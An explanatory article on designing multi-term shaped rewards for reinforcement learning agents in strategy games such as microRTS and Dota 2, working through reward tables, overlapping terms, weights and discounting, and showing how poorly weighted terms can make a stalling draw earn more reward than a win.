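# Designing multi-term rewards for reinforcement learning agents in strategy games, and the strategies that result

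## Strategy games and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives numbers called rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward in later attempts. Strategy games are a common testing ground because they have a clear winner but require plans whose benefits appear only after hundreds or thousands of moves. The obvious reward is +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it. Many designers also reward the agent during play for gathering resources, constructing buildings, producing soldiers or attacking, because an agent that loses every game can't learn from the result which of its moves were good. These extra rewards can greatly speed up learning, but they also change which way of playing collects the most reward, and therefore which strategy the agent learns.

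### A game of microRTS

Much of the work on such rewards uses microRTS (also written μRTS), a small real-time strategy game that Santiago Ontañón developed for research. "Real-time" means that both players give orders at the same time instead of taking turns, and each order takes a while to carry out. The board is a grid of any size (Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues, *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition*, 2018), and each player tries to destroy everything the other owns.

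*Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS* (2025) gives an example starting position in which each player has one worker, one base and two resource mines. The worker harvests resources from a mine and carries them back to the base. The base uses stored resources to produce more workers, and a worker can use them to build a barracks, which produces combat units. The player has to order each of these actions. In StarCraft II, a commercial game of the same kind, a worker ordered once to harvest keeps going back and forth on its own. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gym-μRTS* that a microRTS agent has to order every one-cell step of the round trip, and so has to learn it from scratch.

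*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes how the three types of combat unit match up. Light units are fast and take few resources to build. They can catch ranged units, which shoot from a distance but die quickly at close quarters. Heavy units are slow and take many resources to build, but light units hardly hurt them. Ranged units outpace heavy units and shoot them from out of reach. As a result, no single type of army is best against every opponent.

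The strongest agent that Huang and colleagues trained won against CoacAI, the hand-written program that won the 2020 microRTS competition, usually by attacking early with workers. The agent starts in the top left corner of a 16-by-16 map and CoacAI in the bottom right. Two of the agent's workers harvest while others immediately cross the map to attack, and they destroy the enemy base before CoacAI can use it for long. After that, the agent produces combat units from its barracks for the rest of the game. A player wins when the opponent has no units or buildings left, and the game is a draw if neither player wins before the time limit.

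A macro-strategy is a plan for a player's economy, army and timing. It does not cover the control of single units, such as which enemy a soldier should attack next. The main choice in a macro-strategy is how to use each resource. Spending it on a worker instead of a soldier gives the player more resources later but a smaller army now. A rush is a macro-strategy that favours early attack over economic growth.

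Two rushes are so common that microRTS comes with a ready-made program, or bot, for each. *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning* (2025) describes their rules. The worker-rush bot trains workers without pause, keeps one at the mine and sends the rest to attack the nearest enemy. The light-rush bot trains a single worker, saves up for a barracks, then constantly produces light units and sends each one straight into battle. These crude plans are strong. In the main track of the 2017 competition, the light-rush bot had a win ratio of 0.672 over eight maps, against 0.682 for the winner, although it did much worse on maps with unusual starting positions. A learned rush is therefore not in itself a sign of a bad reward, since rushing is good play on many maps.

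### StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Generals.io

StarCraft II has the same basic structure as microRTS but on a far larger scale. To win, a player has to gather minerals and gas, build production buildings, raise an army and destroy all of the opponent's buildings (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017, *StarCraft II*). A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour, and players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to send scouts.

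In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases that are fully built from the start. Each player controls one hero, who collects gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. The game ends when one team destroys a structure called the ancient in the other team's base, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the world champions in 2019.

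Generals.io reduces the strategy genre to land and soldiers. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) describe the rules in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Every cell a player owns produces one soldier every 50 turns, castles and the player's headquarters (the "general") produce one every other turn, and whoever captures the enemy general wins. Capturing a neutral castle takes 40 to 50 soldiers, so the player is weaker for a while but produces more soldiers afterwards. Players therefore also face the trade-off between economy and army.

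### How an agent learns from reward

At each step the agent receives an observation of the game and picks an action. It picks according to its policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in situation s. In all the systems discussed here the policy is a neural network, and training changes the numbers inside it, of which OpenAI Five had about 159 million. Before training these numbers are random, so the agent plays more or less at random.

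What the agent tries to maximise is its return, the total of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + … = Σ_{k≥0} γ^k · r_{t+k}

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1. Huang and Ontañón (2020) set γ to 0.99 for their microRTS agents in *Action Guidance*. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%. Discounting makes a quick win worth more than a slow one, which is often what the designer wants, but it can also make a distant win worth less than a small immediate reward.

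Most of these systems learn by a policy-gradient method, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent plays a batch of games with its current policy, and a second network, the critic, predicts the return from each situation onward. The algorithm calculates an action's advantage by subtracting the critic's prediction from the return that actually followed. If the critic predicted 2 and the agent went on to collect 3, the advantage is +1, and the algorithm makes that action somewhat more likely in similar situations. A negative advantage makes it less likely. PPO also discourages large changes to the policy in a single update, because one lucky batch of games could otherwise push it a long way in a bad direction. For each action, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the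 action stops contributing to the update. The critic learns from the same games, so its predictions improve along with the play. Both networks learn from the reward the designer has chosen, so if that reward comes mostly from resources, a positive advantage usually means the agent gathered more resources than the critic predicted.

An agent also needs an opponent, which can come from a fixed set of scripted bots or from self-play, where the agent plays itself or its earlier versions. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. Straka and colleagues used only the current version, with the same network playing both sides, and learned from both players' experience. Self-play provides an opponent that is always about as strong as the learner. However, Leenders and colleagues note that agents become tuned to their recent opponents and can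 fail against a strategy they have not seen for some time. The choice of opponent also affects how much reward a strategy earns. A greedy economic plan may collect a lot against an opponent that never attacks but very little against a rush.

### Why winning alone is a poor teacher

A win/loss reward, which papers often call the sparse reward, comes only at the end of a game and depends on the result. It is the default in microRTS and has the advantage of rewarding exactly what the designer wants. The StarCraft II version gives 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and Vinyals and colleagues call it the real reward that they care about.

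An agent begins by playing at random, which makes it hard to win a microRTS game. It has to find the enemy and destroy every unit and building before time runs out. To reach the enemy, it must repeatedly choose "move" from six types of action and the right direction from four. Crossing a 16-by-16 map from corner to corner takes 30 such moves, and at each step the policy could instead order the worker to build something or do nothing. Building an army is harder still, because the agent has to harvest resources, return them, build a barracks, produce a unit and then move that unit away from the barracks so that the next one can come out. In one ordinary-looking position that Ontañón and colleagues show, a player had 1,008,288 possible combinations of orders, compared with about 35 possible moves for a chess player.

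Generals.io has simpler rules but the same difficulty. The two generals start at least 17 steps apart, and Straka and colleagues report that a randomly initialised policy rarely finds the enemy general. Self-play does not solve this at first, because neither side has learned to finish a game and both receive zero for a draw. Even a reward for something much easier than winning can be too rare. In *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS*, Huang and Ontañón (2019) rewarded agents only for harvesting and delivering resources, and warned that on larger maps an agent may need thousands of exploratory steps before it receives any reward. If every game in a batch returns zero and the critic already predicts zero, every advantage is zero and the policy has nothing to learn from. Consistent with this, the microRTS agents that Huang and Ontañón trained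 only on the game's result averaged a score near zero against an opponent that moved mostly at random.

When the agent finally wins a game, it faces the credit assignment problem of working out which of its actions led to the win. With a reward of 1 at the final step T and nothing before, the return after an action at step t is γ^(T−t), which depends only on how long before the end the action came. A worker that spent 50 steps walking into a wall gets the same credit as the worker beside it that was harvesting. Games with more harvesting are won more often, so the difference shows up over many games, but the returns are very noisy and the agent needs a large number of finished games to detect it. A good critic would help by assigning a higher value to the position after a delivery of resources, but it has to learn which positions are good from the same rare wins.

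Longer games make this worse. A chess game takes about 80 moves and a game of Go about 150, while OpenAI Five made roughly 20,000 decisions in a typical game of Dota 2. Vinyals and colleagues observe that in StarCraft II, an agent chooses early in the game which units to build, and the consequences may not show until the armies meet. By then the agent has taken thousands of other actions, and the result at the end of the game is the only feedback on all of them.

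### Adding terms to the reward

The common remedy is to pay for useful things as they happen. An intermediate reward is any reward during play for something other than the final result. A composite reward, which papers often call a shaped reward, adds several of them to the win/loss reward:

r = w_win·r_win + Σ w_i·r_i

Here r_win is the win/loss reward, which is zero at every step except the last. Each r_i is a term, a quantity that the game software measures at every step, such as the number of resources a worker has just harvested or the number of attacks the agent has just ordered. The designer multiplies each term by a weight, w_i. A negative weight turns a term into a penalty. Leenders and colleagues use a reward of this form in microRTS, with one term for the result and others for handling resources, ordering buildings, attacking and ordering combat units.

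Both difficulties become smaller. A random policy will harvest something long before it wins a game, so the first reward comes early. The reward also arrives at the moment of the harvest, so the credit is divided among few actions. The agent can then learn in stages. Once it has learned to harvest, it can gather enough resources to build a barracks, and once it has a barracks, it will sooner or later produce a soldier and be rewarded for that too.

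The price is a change in the objective. Because the reward is a sum, the return is one too:

G = w_win·G_win + Σ w_i·G_i

where G_win is the discounted return from the result and G_i the discounted total of term i over the game. The learning algorithm raises G and is indifferent to which part the increase comes from. The weights therefore act as exchange rates between winning and everything else. Take an invented example in which a win pays 10 and each harvested resource pays 1, and leave discounting aside. An agent that harvests 5 resources and wins by a quick attack collects 15. An agent that harvests 20 and lets the clock run out collects 20. PPO will favour the second agent's way of playing, although it never wins a game.

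Researchers who use composite rewards know that maximising them may not maximise the chance of winning. Leenders and colleagues say that their intermediate terms do not necessarily rank policies in the same order as the win rate does. Huang and Ontañón give the example of a chess program that gets a point for every captured piece, which might learn to capture as many as possible and still lose. Berner and colleagues wanted the policy with the best chance of beating professional players, but in practice they maximised a reward with extra signals for events such as collecting resources and characters dying. They judged those signals important for successful training.

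## Choosing which events to reward

An intermediate reward needs an exact definition before the game software can calculate it. A designer may want the agent to "build up its economy", but the software can only count things such as harvest orders, resources delivered or workers alive. These counts usually rise together, but an agent can raise one without the others, and it will learn to do so if that is the easiest way to collect reward. Designers have chosen quite different events to reward, even for the same game.

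### Two rewards for microRTS

Gym-μRTS is the software that Huang and colleagues released for training agents to play microRTS. Its reward covers nearly the same events as the one that Leenders and colleagues used five years later, but the amounts differ:

| Event | Huang and colleagues | Leenders and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | +10 | +10 |
| Losing | −10 | −10 |
| Running out of time | 0 | 0 |
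| Harvesting a resource | +1 | +0.3 |
| Returning a resource to the base | – | +0.3 |
| Producing a worker | +1 | – |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Attacking | +1 | +0.6 (−0.6 for attacking one's own side) |
| Producing a combat unit | +4 | +0.5 |

Huang and colleagues picked their weights by hand and did very little tuning, but later researchers still adopted them. *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments* (2023) uses the same values for the result, harvesting, attacking and constructing buildings to train a different type of neural network on microRTS. A published reward can thus become a standard before anyone has tested its terms individually.

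The two rewards differ most in how they treat an army. The newer one, from Leenders and colleagues, mainly rewards using combat units, while the older Gym-μRTS reward also gives a lot for producing them. If a combat unit attacks five times before it dies, the agent collects 9 with the Gym-μRTS reward, including 4 for producing the unit, and 3.5 with the newer reward, including only 0.5 for producing it.

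They also disagree about whether to reward producing workers. An agent early in training can easily find this reward, because the base can produce a worker from a single order. But a worker is only useful for what it does afterwards, and other terms already reward that. Leenders and colleagues give 0.6 for each complete trip to the mine and back, so a worker that makes ten trips adds 6 without a separate reward for producing it. Their comparison agent trained on the same reward, so the comparison does not show whether leaving out a worker reward helped.

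Both rewards give the same amount for every type of combat unit, so the cheapest type earns the most reward per resource spent. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) corrected for this by scaling the reward for each type by its build time, so that expensive units earned more. The resulting agent, RAISocketAI, won the 2023 microRTS competition and was the first agent trained by deep reinforcement learning to do so. Its training differed from that of earlier agents in many other ways, so the win is only weak evidence that this change helped.

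### OpenAI Five's reward for Dota 2

Dota 2 has more kinds of events, and OpenAI Five's reward has a longer list of terms. Berner and colleagues wrote the list once, at the start of the project, using what team members knew about the game. They chose results that human players generally agree are good, and made only small changes when new versions of Dota 2 came out.

A few words of Dota vocabulary help in reading the list. Creeps are small soldiers that no player controls. They march towards the enemy base in a constant stream along three paths, called lanes. A player gets a "last hit" by striking the blow that kills an enemy creep, and "denies" a creep by killing one from the player's own side. Couriers carry items from the shop to the heroes. These are the main terms:

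| Event | Weight | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Team |
| Change in the ancient's health | 5 for its full health | Team |
| Barracks destroyed | 6 | Team |
| Tower destroyed | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Team |
| Death of the courier | −2 | Team |
| Death of the hero | −1 | Hero |
| Change in the hero's health | 2 for its full health | Hero |
| Gold gained | 0.006 per unit | Hero |
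| Experience gained | 0.002 per unit | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Last hit | −0.16 | Hero |
| Deny | 0.15 | Hero |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | Hero |

"Team" means all five heroes receive the full amount. "Hero" means only the hero concerned receives it, although a setting called team spirit later spreads these individual rewards across the team.

Some of the weights look wrong unless they are read together with the other terms. Killing an enemy hero has a negative weight, although it is usually good play, and the reward for winning is smaller than the reward for destroying barracks. But destroying the enemy ancient, for example, gives a team 5 for the ancient's health as well as 5 for the win.

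### Paying for an order or for its effect

Orders take time to carry out, so a designer has to decide when the agent gets its reward. Both microRTS rewards come as soon as the agent gives the order. An attack in microRTS takes five frames, and Huang and colleagues give the reward on the first.

Delaying the reward by five frames would reduce its discounted value by only about 5%, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.95. Giving the reward immediately matters more for credit assignment. An immediate reward counts only towards the return of that order and earlier ones, while a reward that arrives five frames late also counts towards every order the agent gave in the meantime, including orders to workers on the other side of the map.

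Rewarding an action as soon as it is ordered also makes it possible to credit individual units. Huang and colleagues tested two control methods. In the first, the policy picks an order for one unit at a time, and after each order the software simulates the resulting position and records any reward for that order. In the second, the policy orders all units at once and receives a single reward for the whole set. If a harvest were rewarded only on completion, the first method would have no reward to record when the order was given.

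The drawback of rewarding orders is that the agent keeps the reward even when an order fails. For example, the target of an attack may move away before the blow lands, or the enemy may kill a worker before it finishes a barracks. Leenders and colleagues acknowledge that their attack term measures neither damage nor kills.

A competition bot called Droplet often beat the best Gym-μRTS agent by destroying its first barracks. The agent then kept trying to build another until it ran out of resources, and each attempt earned it another 0.2. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely having lost a barracks in training, and a reward of 0.2 is too small to be a likely cause. But a term that rewarded only barracks still standing would have given the agent nothing for the failed attempts.

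Rewarding effects creates its own measurement problems. Leenders and colleagues' main agent follows commands such as "produce heavy units" and gets a separate reward for obeying them. The software detects production by increases in the number of living units, so it misses a new unit if another dies at the same moment, and it credits the agent for units ordered before the command arrived.

As a rule of thumb, rewarding the agent for giving an order works well when the effect almost always follows, as with harvesting at a safe mine. It is safer to reward the effect itself when the opponent can prevent it, as with attacks and buildings near the front.

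### Attacks, damage and kills

A designer can reward combat by counting attacks, damage or kills. Attacks are the easiest for an agent early in training to produce, and kills are the closest to what the designer wants. Damage falls between the two in both respects.

When an agent is rewarded for each attack, it gets more reward for kills that take more attacks. If a strong unit kills an enemy in one blow and a weak unit needs four, the weak unit's kill brings four times the reward. The count can also reward attacks on the wrong target. Leenders and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting attacks on the agent's own side.

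Damage does not have the first problem, because an enemy has the same number of hit points whoever attacks it. But in most strategy games a badly wounded unit fights as well as a healthy one, so it is usually better to kill one enemy than to wound three. A pure damage term gives the same reward for both. *Two-Bridge* (2026), a StarCraft II benchmark in which five units can win by navigating to a goal or by destroying the enemy, therefore has both a damage term and a bonus for each kill.

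In OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues give two-thirds of a building's value in proportion to the health it loses and the last third when it is destroyed. A tower worth 2.25 therefore yields up to 1.5 for damage and 0.75 for destroying it. A team that has to retreat halfway still gets some reward for the damage it did, but it has a reason to come back for the rest.

### Gains, holdings and losses

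A designer can reward the agent for gaining something or for still having it. Suppose soldiers have a weight of 1, and the agent produces a soldier that dies 100 steps later. There are three ways to calculate the reward:

- If the term counts soldiers produced, the agent collects 1 and keeps it.
- If the term counts soldiers alive at each step, the agent collects 100.
- If the term counts changes in the number of soldiers alive, the agent collects 1 when the soldier appears and loses 1 when it dies, which adds up to 0.

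These totals ignore discounting, but they show how much three ways of rewarding the agent for soldiers can differ. Counting soldiers produced gives the agent no direct reason to keep them alive. Counting living soldiers at each step makes an early soldier worth far more than a late one, and a long game worth more than a short one. Counting changes in the number of soldiers avoids both problems, and potential functions extend the same idea to a score for the whole position.

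Berner and colleagues reward OpenAI Five when a hero gains gold and subtract nothing when the hero spends or loses it. If the reward instead followed the amount of gold a hero holds, every item purchase would reduce the reward. The harvesting reward in microRTS also isn't taken back when the agent spends the resource.

Leenders and colleagues found a compromise for their command-following agent. When commanded to produce a certain kind of army, the agent also gets a reward for progress towards a barracks. A score rises from 0 to 0.3 as the agent saves up five resources, stands at 0.6 while a worker is constructing a building, and reaches 1 once a barracks exists. The agent receives three times any increase over the highest score it has reached since the command began. It therefore loses no reward when it spends its savings, gains none by rebuilding a lost barracks, and can collect at most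 3 for each command.

Rewards also differ in how they treat losses. Neither microRTS reward in the table above has a penalty for losing a unit, so the agent feels the loss only through the harvests and attacks that the unit can no longer make. OpenAI Five has two penalties, one for lost health and one for dying. The health term is not a straight line. Berner and colleagues convert a hero's remaining fraction of health, x, into a score:

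h(x) = (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

The score is 1 at full health, about 0.72 at half health and 0 at death. With the weight of 2, a hero loses about 0.56 in reward when it falls from full to half health, and about 1.44 when it falls from half health to death. Dying also carries a separate penalty of 1. The curve makes the agent careful with a badly hurt hero without making it avoid all minor damage.

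*Two-Bridge* gives one of its agents no separate penalty for deaths, because the team has already lost reward as the dying unit lost health. The reward weights damage to the enemy and damage to the team equally, at 0.05, and adds a bonus for kills, so trading one unit for one enemy leaves the team slightly ahead. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) instead scores health and deaths on both sides for each group of units. It also adds 10 when the agent's side turns a disadvantage into an advantage and subtracts 10 when it loses an advantage. These two terms cancel if the agent gives up a lead and wins it back, so it gains nothing from doing so.

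Heavier penalties make an agent more careful, but they can also make it avoid fighting altogether. One safeguard is to penalize avoidance heavily. In *Two-Bridge*, the penalty is 15 for running out of time and 10 for losing the whole team in combat. The two microRTS rewards give 0 when time runs out and −10 for a loss, so an agent that expects to lose has a reason to stall.

### Double counting

Two terms overlap when a single event triggers both. The agent then receives the sum of the two, so neither term's weight alone gives the total reward for the event. Such overlaps explain the strangest numbers in OpenAI Five's reward.

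The agent gets reward for gold and experience, and a hero gains a lot of both by killing an enemy hero. Berner and colleagues considered the total too high, so they subtracted 0.6 for each kill, though the net reward for a kill is still positive. They gave last hits a weight of −0.16 for the same reason. They report that this lowers the total reward for a last hit to about 0.4, which means that the gold and experience alone are worth about 0.56.

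The designers could have reduced the weight of gold instead, but that would also have lowered the reward for gold that heroes gain in other ways. A correction term changes the reward for only one event. However, it makes the list of weights hard to interpret, because someone who saw only "killing an enemy hero: −0.6" would wrongly conclude that the designers wanted to discourage kills.

A correction is right only for the game and weights it was calculated for. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) uses Honor of Kings, a mobile game of the same type as Dota 2. Its weights for gold, health, dying and killing a hero are 0.006, 2, −1 and −0.6, the same as in OpenAI Five's reward. But its weight for experience is 0.006, three times as high as OpenAI Five's, and a kill may not bring the same amounts of gold and experience in both games. The same −0.6 therefore leaves a different total reward for a kill.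 An earlier agent for the game, described in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), had a weight of −0.5 for a kill but +0.5 for a last hit, so the last-hit term adds to the reward for gold and experience instead of reducing it.

Overlapping rewards can be useful, as long as the designer knows what they add up to. OpenAI Five has two rewards for winning, so a team gets some reward for damaging the ancient even if it fails to destroy it. Harvesting a resource and returning it are two halves of one trip, and rewarding each half helps an agent that has learned only to harvest.

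Rewards also overlap, more loosely, when one event makes another possible. In Gym-μRTS, an agent gets reward for harvesting a resource, then for the combat unit it produces with its resources, then for each of the unit's attacks. No single event counts twice, but a plan that goes through all these stages earns much more reward along the way than one that wins with the workers already on the map.

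### Subtracting the opponent's reward

In a two-sided game, one side's gain is the other's loss, but intermediate rewards don't automatically work that way. If both sides gather resources in peace, both earn rewards, and in self-play they may learn to leave each other alone.

Berner and colleagues prevented this by subtracting the average reward of the five enemy heroes from the reward of each hero:

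r′_i = r_i − (1/5)·Σ_j r_j

Here r_i is what hero i earned from the terms in the table, and j runs over the enemy heroes. If a hero gains 100 gold, it earns 0.6. This raises its team's average reward by 0.12, so each of the five enemies loses 0.12. Together they lose 0.6, so the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero. If both teams gather gold equally fast, neither team earns a net reward from it. A team can now improve its reward by gathering faster or by stopping the other team from gathering.

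Subtracting the opposing team's average reward also creates rewards that are not in the list. OpenAI Five has no term for damaging an enemy hero. But when an enemy hero goes from full health to death, it receives −2 for its health and −1 for dying. Its team's average reward falls by 0.6, so each of the five opposing heroes gains 0.6, for a total of 3. A kill is therefore rewarded through the victim's health and death as well as through the killer's gold and experience. Any correction for double counting has to include these indirect rewards.

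Subtraction also makes the returns noisier, because the reward for an agent's action then depends partly on what the enemy happens to be doing at that moment, perhaps out of sight on the other side of the map.

*Hokoff* (2024), which provides game data and benchmarks for Honor of Kings, uses the same subtraction with teams of three. Other designers compare what the two sides hold instead of what they have just earned. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts*, the reward for the overall battle plan is the total hit points of the agent's units minus the enemy's. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), whose agent plays Generals.io, takes the logarithm of a ratio between the two players. An agent with 20 soldiers against 10 then gets the same score as one with 200 against 100, and the score changes sign if the players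 swap places. A simple difference would score the second lead ten times as high, although the first may be just as decisive.

Rewarding an agent for its advantage over the opponent doesn't always help. Goodfriend tried a reward for the difference between the two sides' units, valued by production cost. It did not help in training the main model, and later models mostly did not use it.

### A penalty for being in the wrong lane

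The terms so far reward or penalise events during play, but Berner and colleagues added OpenAI Five's penalty for being in the wrong lane to break a habit they had observed. At one stage of training, the five heroes stayed together in a single lane and fought anyone who came their way. This brought more reward in the short run but less in the long run, because nobody collected the resources in the other two lanes. Small changes in behaviour didn't break the habit, since one hero that left the group would usually do worse until the others adapted too.

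The solution was to assign each hero at random to one or more lanes at the start of a training game. A hero lost 0.15 for every second it spent outside its assigned lanes, so ten seconds in the wrong lane reduced its reward by 1.5, more than the penalty for dying. The designers did not know which arrangement of heroes was best, so they used random assignments to expose the agent to many. The agent could see its assignment, which let it learn to play each arrangement.

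Berner and colleagues later trained an agent without lane assignments for comparison, and it learned about as well. They concluded that the penalty may not have been necessary. The problem was real and the penalty was a plausible fix, but the agent might have stopped the habit without it. A term added to correct a habit needs this kind of comparison before it becomes a permanent part of the reward.

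### Listing terms and finding overlaps

A designer can apply these lessons with a list and a table.

1. Write down what a player has to do to win, starting with the first thing a beginner could achieve by accident. In microRTS the list might be: harvest, return the resource, build a barracks, produce a combat unit, reach the enemy, damage something, destroy everything.
2. For each item, find a quantity that the game software can measure. Write down whether the agent gets its reward for the order or the effect, and whether it loses the reward if the effect is undone. Drop an item if the agent will learn it anyway because a later item depends on it and is easy enough to reach.
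3. Make a table with a row for each important event in the game and a column for each term. The events should include bad ones, such as losing a worker or running out of time. In each cell, enter the reward that the event brings through that term. If the opponent's reward is subtracted, fill in the opponent's terms too.
4. Add up each row. Two or more entries in a row mean an overlap. For an enemy hero's death in Dota 2, the row has entries for gold, experience, the kill correction, the victim's health and the victim's death. If the total is higher than intended, remove a term, lower a weight or add a correction.
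5. Compare the totals of events that compete for the same resources, such as producing a worker and producing a soldier. Then look for sequences that the agent could repeat without getting closer to winning, such as building something, losing it and building it again. If one round of the sequence earns a positive total, change a definition so that the repetition earns nothing.
6. Record a few games between existing bots and calculate every term for them. A single event that produces an unexpectedly large reward usually points to an overlap that the table missed, because the rules of the game link two quantities that seemed separate on paper.

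## Setting the weights

A weight alone does not determine how strongly its term influences play. That also depends on how often the agent can collect the term and how soon. If a plan collects term i at times t₁, t₂, … (counted in steps from now), the term adds this amount to the return:

C_i = w_i · (γ^t₁ + γ^t₂ + …)

Without discounting, this is simply the weight multiplied by the count.

A small weight can therefore matter a lot. OpenAI Five's reward has a weight of 0.006 for a unit of gold and 5 for a win, so a hero gets as much reward for gaining 833 gold as for winning. In a team game, the number of players who receive the reward matters too. Berner and colleagues note that when the five heroes share their individual rewards equally, a team reward counts five times as much in total as an individual reward of the same weight. Each hero then gets 0.0012 for each unit of gold that any one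 of them gains, so the team must gain about 4,170 gold to match the reward for a win.

A reward term affects the choice between two plans only through the difference in the reward it gives them. If every sensible plan produces ten workers, the worker term adds the same amount to each and favours none, whatever its weight.

### A rush and a long draw

The following example applies the Gym-μRTS weights to two hypothetical plans. In the first, the agent wins with an early worker rush. In the second, it builds an economy and an army, fights a little, and lets the time run out.

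| Event | Weight | Count in the rush | Reward | Count in the long game | Reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting a resource | 1 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 | +35 |
| Producing a worker | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | +5 |
| Constructing a building | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Producing a combat unit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 48 | +48 |
| Attacking | 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | +20 |
| Result | 10 for a win | win | 10 | draw | 0 | −10 |
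| **Total** | | | **30** | | **128.4** | **+98.4** |

The draw yields more than four times as much reward as the win. Combat units account for the largest part of the difference, although the agent produces only twelve of them. The two barracks add little to it.

A comparison like this is only useful if the game allows both plans. Suppose a worker costs 1 resource, a cheap combat unit 2 and a barracks 5. The long game then needs 10 + 24 + 10 = 44 resources, four more than the agent harvests, so the agent has to start with at least four. If it starts with none, it can build ten combat units instead of twelve, and the total reward falls only to 120.4.

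The plan also has to fit into the available time. Huang and colleagues ended training games after 2,000 ticks (the game's time steps), so a player must average two harvests per 100 ticks to reach 40. In *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning*, eight language models played microRTS through ready-made skills, mostly on a small 8-by-8 map, and harvested between 0.98 and 2.32 resources per 100 time units. At those rates, a player would harvest 20 to 46 resources in 2,000 ticks, so 40 is ambitious but realistic.

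To find out how large the win reward would have to be, call it w and leave the other weights alone. The rush pays 20 + w and the long draw 128.4, so the rush pays more only if

w > 128.4 − 20 = 108.4

That is almost eleven times the actual value, and it assumes that the rush always succeeds. If the rush wins with probability p and otherwise loses, and the penalty for losing equals the win reward w, its expected reward is 20 + w(2p − 1). With a 75% chance of winning, w has to exceed about 217. With a 50% chance or less, no win reward is large enough, because the draw avoids the risk of losing.

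If the long game ends in a win instead of a draw, its total reward is 108.4 higher than the rush's, however large w is, because both plans receive w. Only discounting or a change to the intermediate weights can alter that gap. A designer who wants the agent to choose freely between fast and slow wins therefore has to examine the intermediate terms.

Leenders and colleagues chose weights that produce a smaller gap. If the agent returns every resource it harvests, the rush earns 9 from intermediate terms and the long game earns 48.4. The win reward would have to exceed 39.4, about four times its actual value of 10. Most of the improvement comes from lowering the reward for a combat unit from 4 to 0.5.

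Yet Huang and colleagues' best agent did rush CoacAI, and it won 91% of its games against a pool of bots. One likely reason is that an opponent like CoacAI attacks long before an agent can finish 2,000 ticks of harvesting. An agent that keeps harvesting during a rush may lose its workers early and collect very little of the 128.4. The researchers also trained each version of their agent four times from different random starting points and picked the best run by its win/loss results, so they would have rejected a run that collected a lot of reward without winning.

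### The value of a distant win

At different distances, a win worth 10 adds this much to the discounted return:

| Steps until the win | Value now, γ = 0.99 | Value now, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 6.05 | 9.51 |
| 100 | 3.66 | 9.05 |
| 200 | 1.34 | 8.19 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 6.06 |
| 1,000 | less than 0.001 | 3.68 |

Both microRTS reward designs use a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so a win with a weight of 10 is worth 3.66 when it is 100 steps away. In Gym-μRTS, that is less than the 4 the agent gets for ordering one combat unit now. The win's weight would have to be about 30 for a win 200 steps away to match the reward for that unit.

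Discounting also reduces the rewards for stalling. Spread evenly over 2,000 ticks, the long game's 128.4 comes to about 0.064 per tick. At γ = 0.99, a steady reward is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100 times its amount per tick, so continuing the long game is worth only about 6.4 at any moment. If the agent can win on the next tick, it should, because the win is worth 10. If it must give up all other rewards while it attacks, attacking is better only when the win is less than about 44 ticks away.

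A higher discount factor therefore strengthens both the incentive to win and the incentive to delay winning and keep collecting income. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the value of a win 100 steps away from 3.66 to 9.05, but it also increases the value of the long game's income, measured at the start of the game, from 6.4 to about 56. A designer who changes γ has to compare the plans again.

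Berner and colleagues express the discount factor as a horizon in game time:

H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the duration of one step, which is 0.133 seconds for OpenAI Five. A γ of about 0.9993 gives a horizon of 180 seconds. With that horizon, a win worth 5 that is ten minutes away has a discounted value of about 0.18, the same as the reward for 30 units of gold. With a horizon of 840 seconds, the longest in OpenAI Five's training, the same win has a discounted value of about 2.4.

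To test the effect, the researchers took an agent trained with a horizon of 3 minutes and continued its training with several other horizons. Agents with longer horizons beat the original agent more often, with diminishing gains up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes. The experiment started from a skilled agent because the researchers did not expect a beginner to plan that far ahead, so it does not show that a long horizon is best from the start of training.

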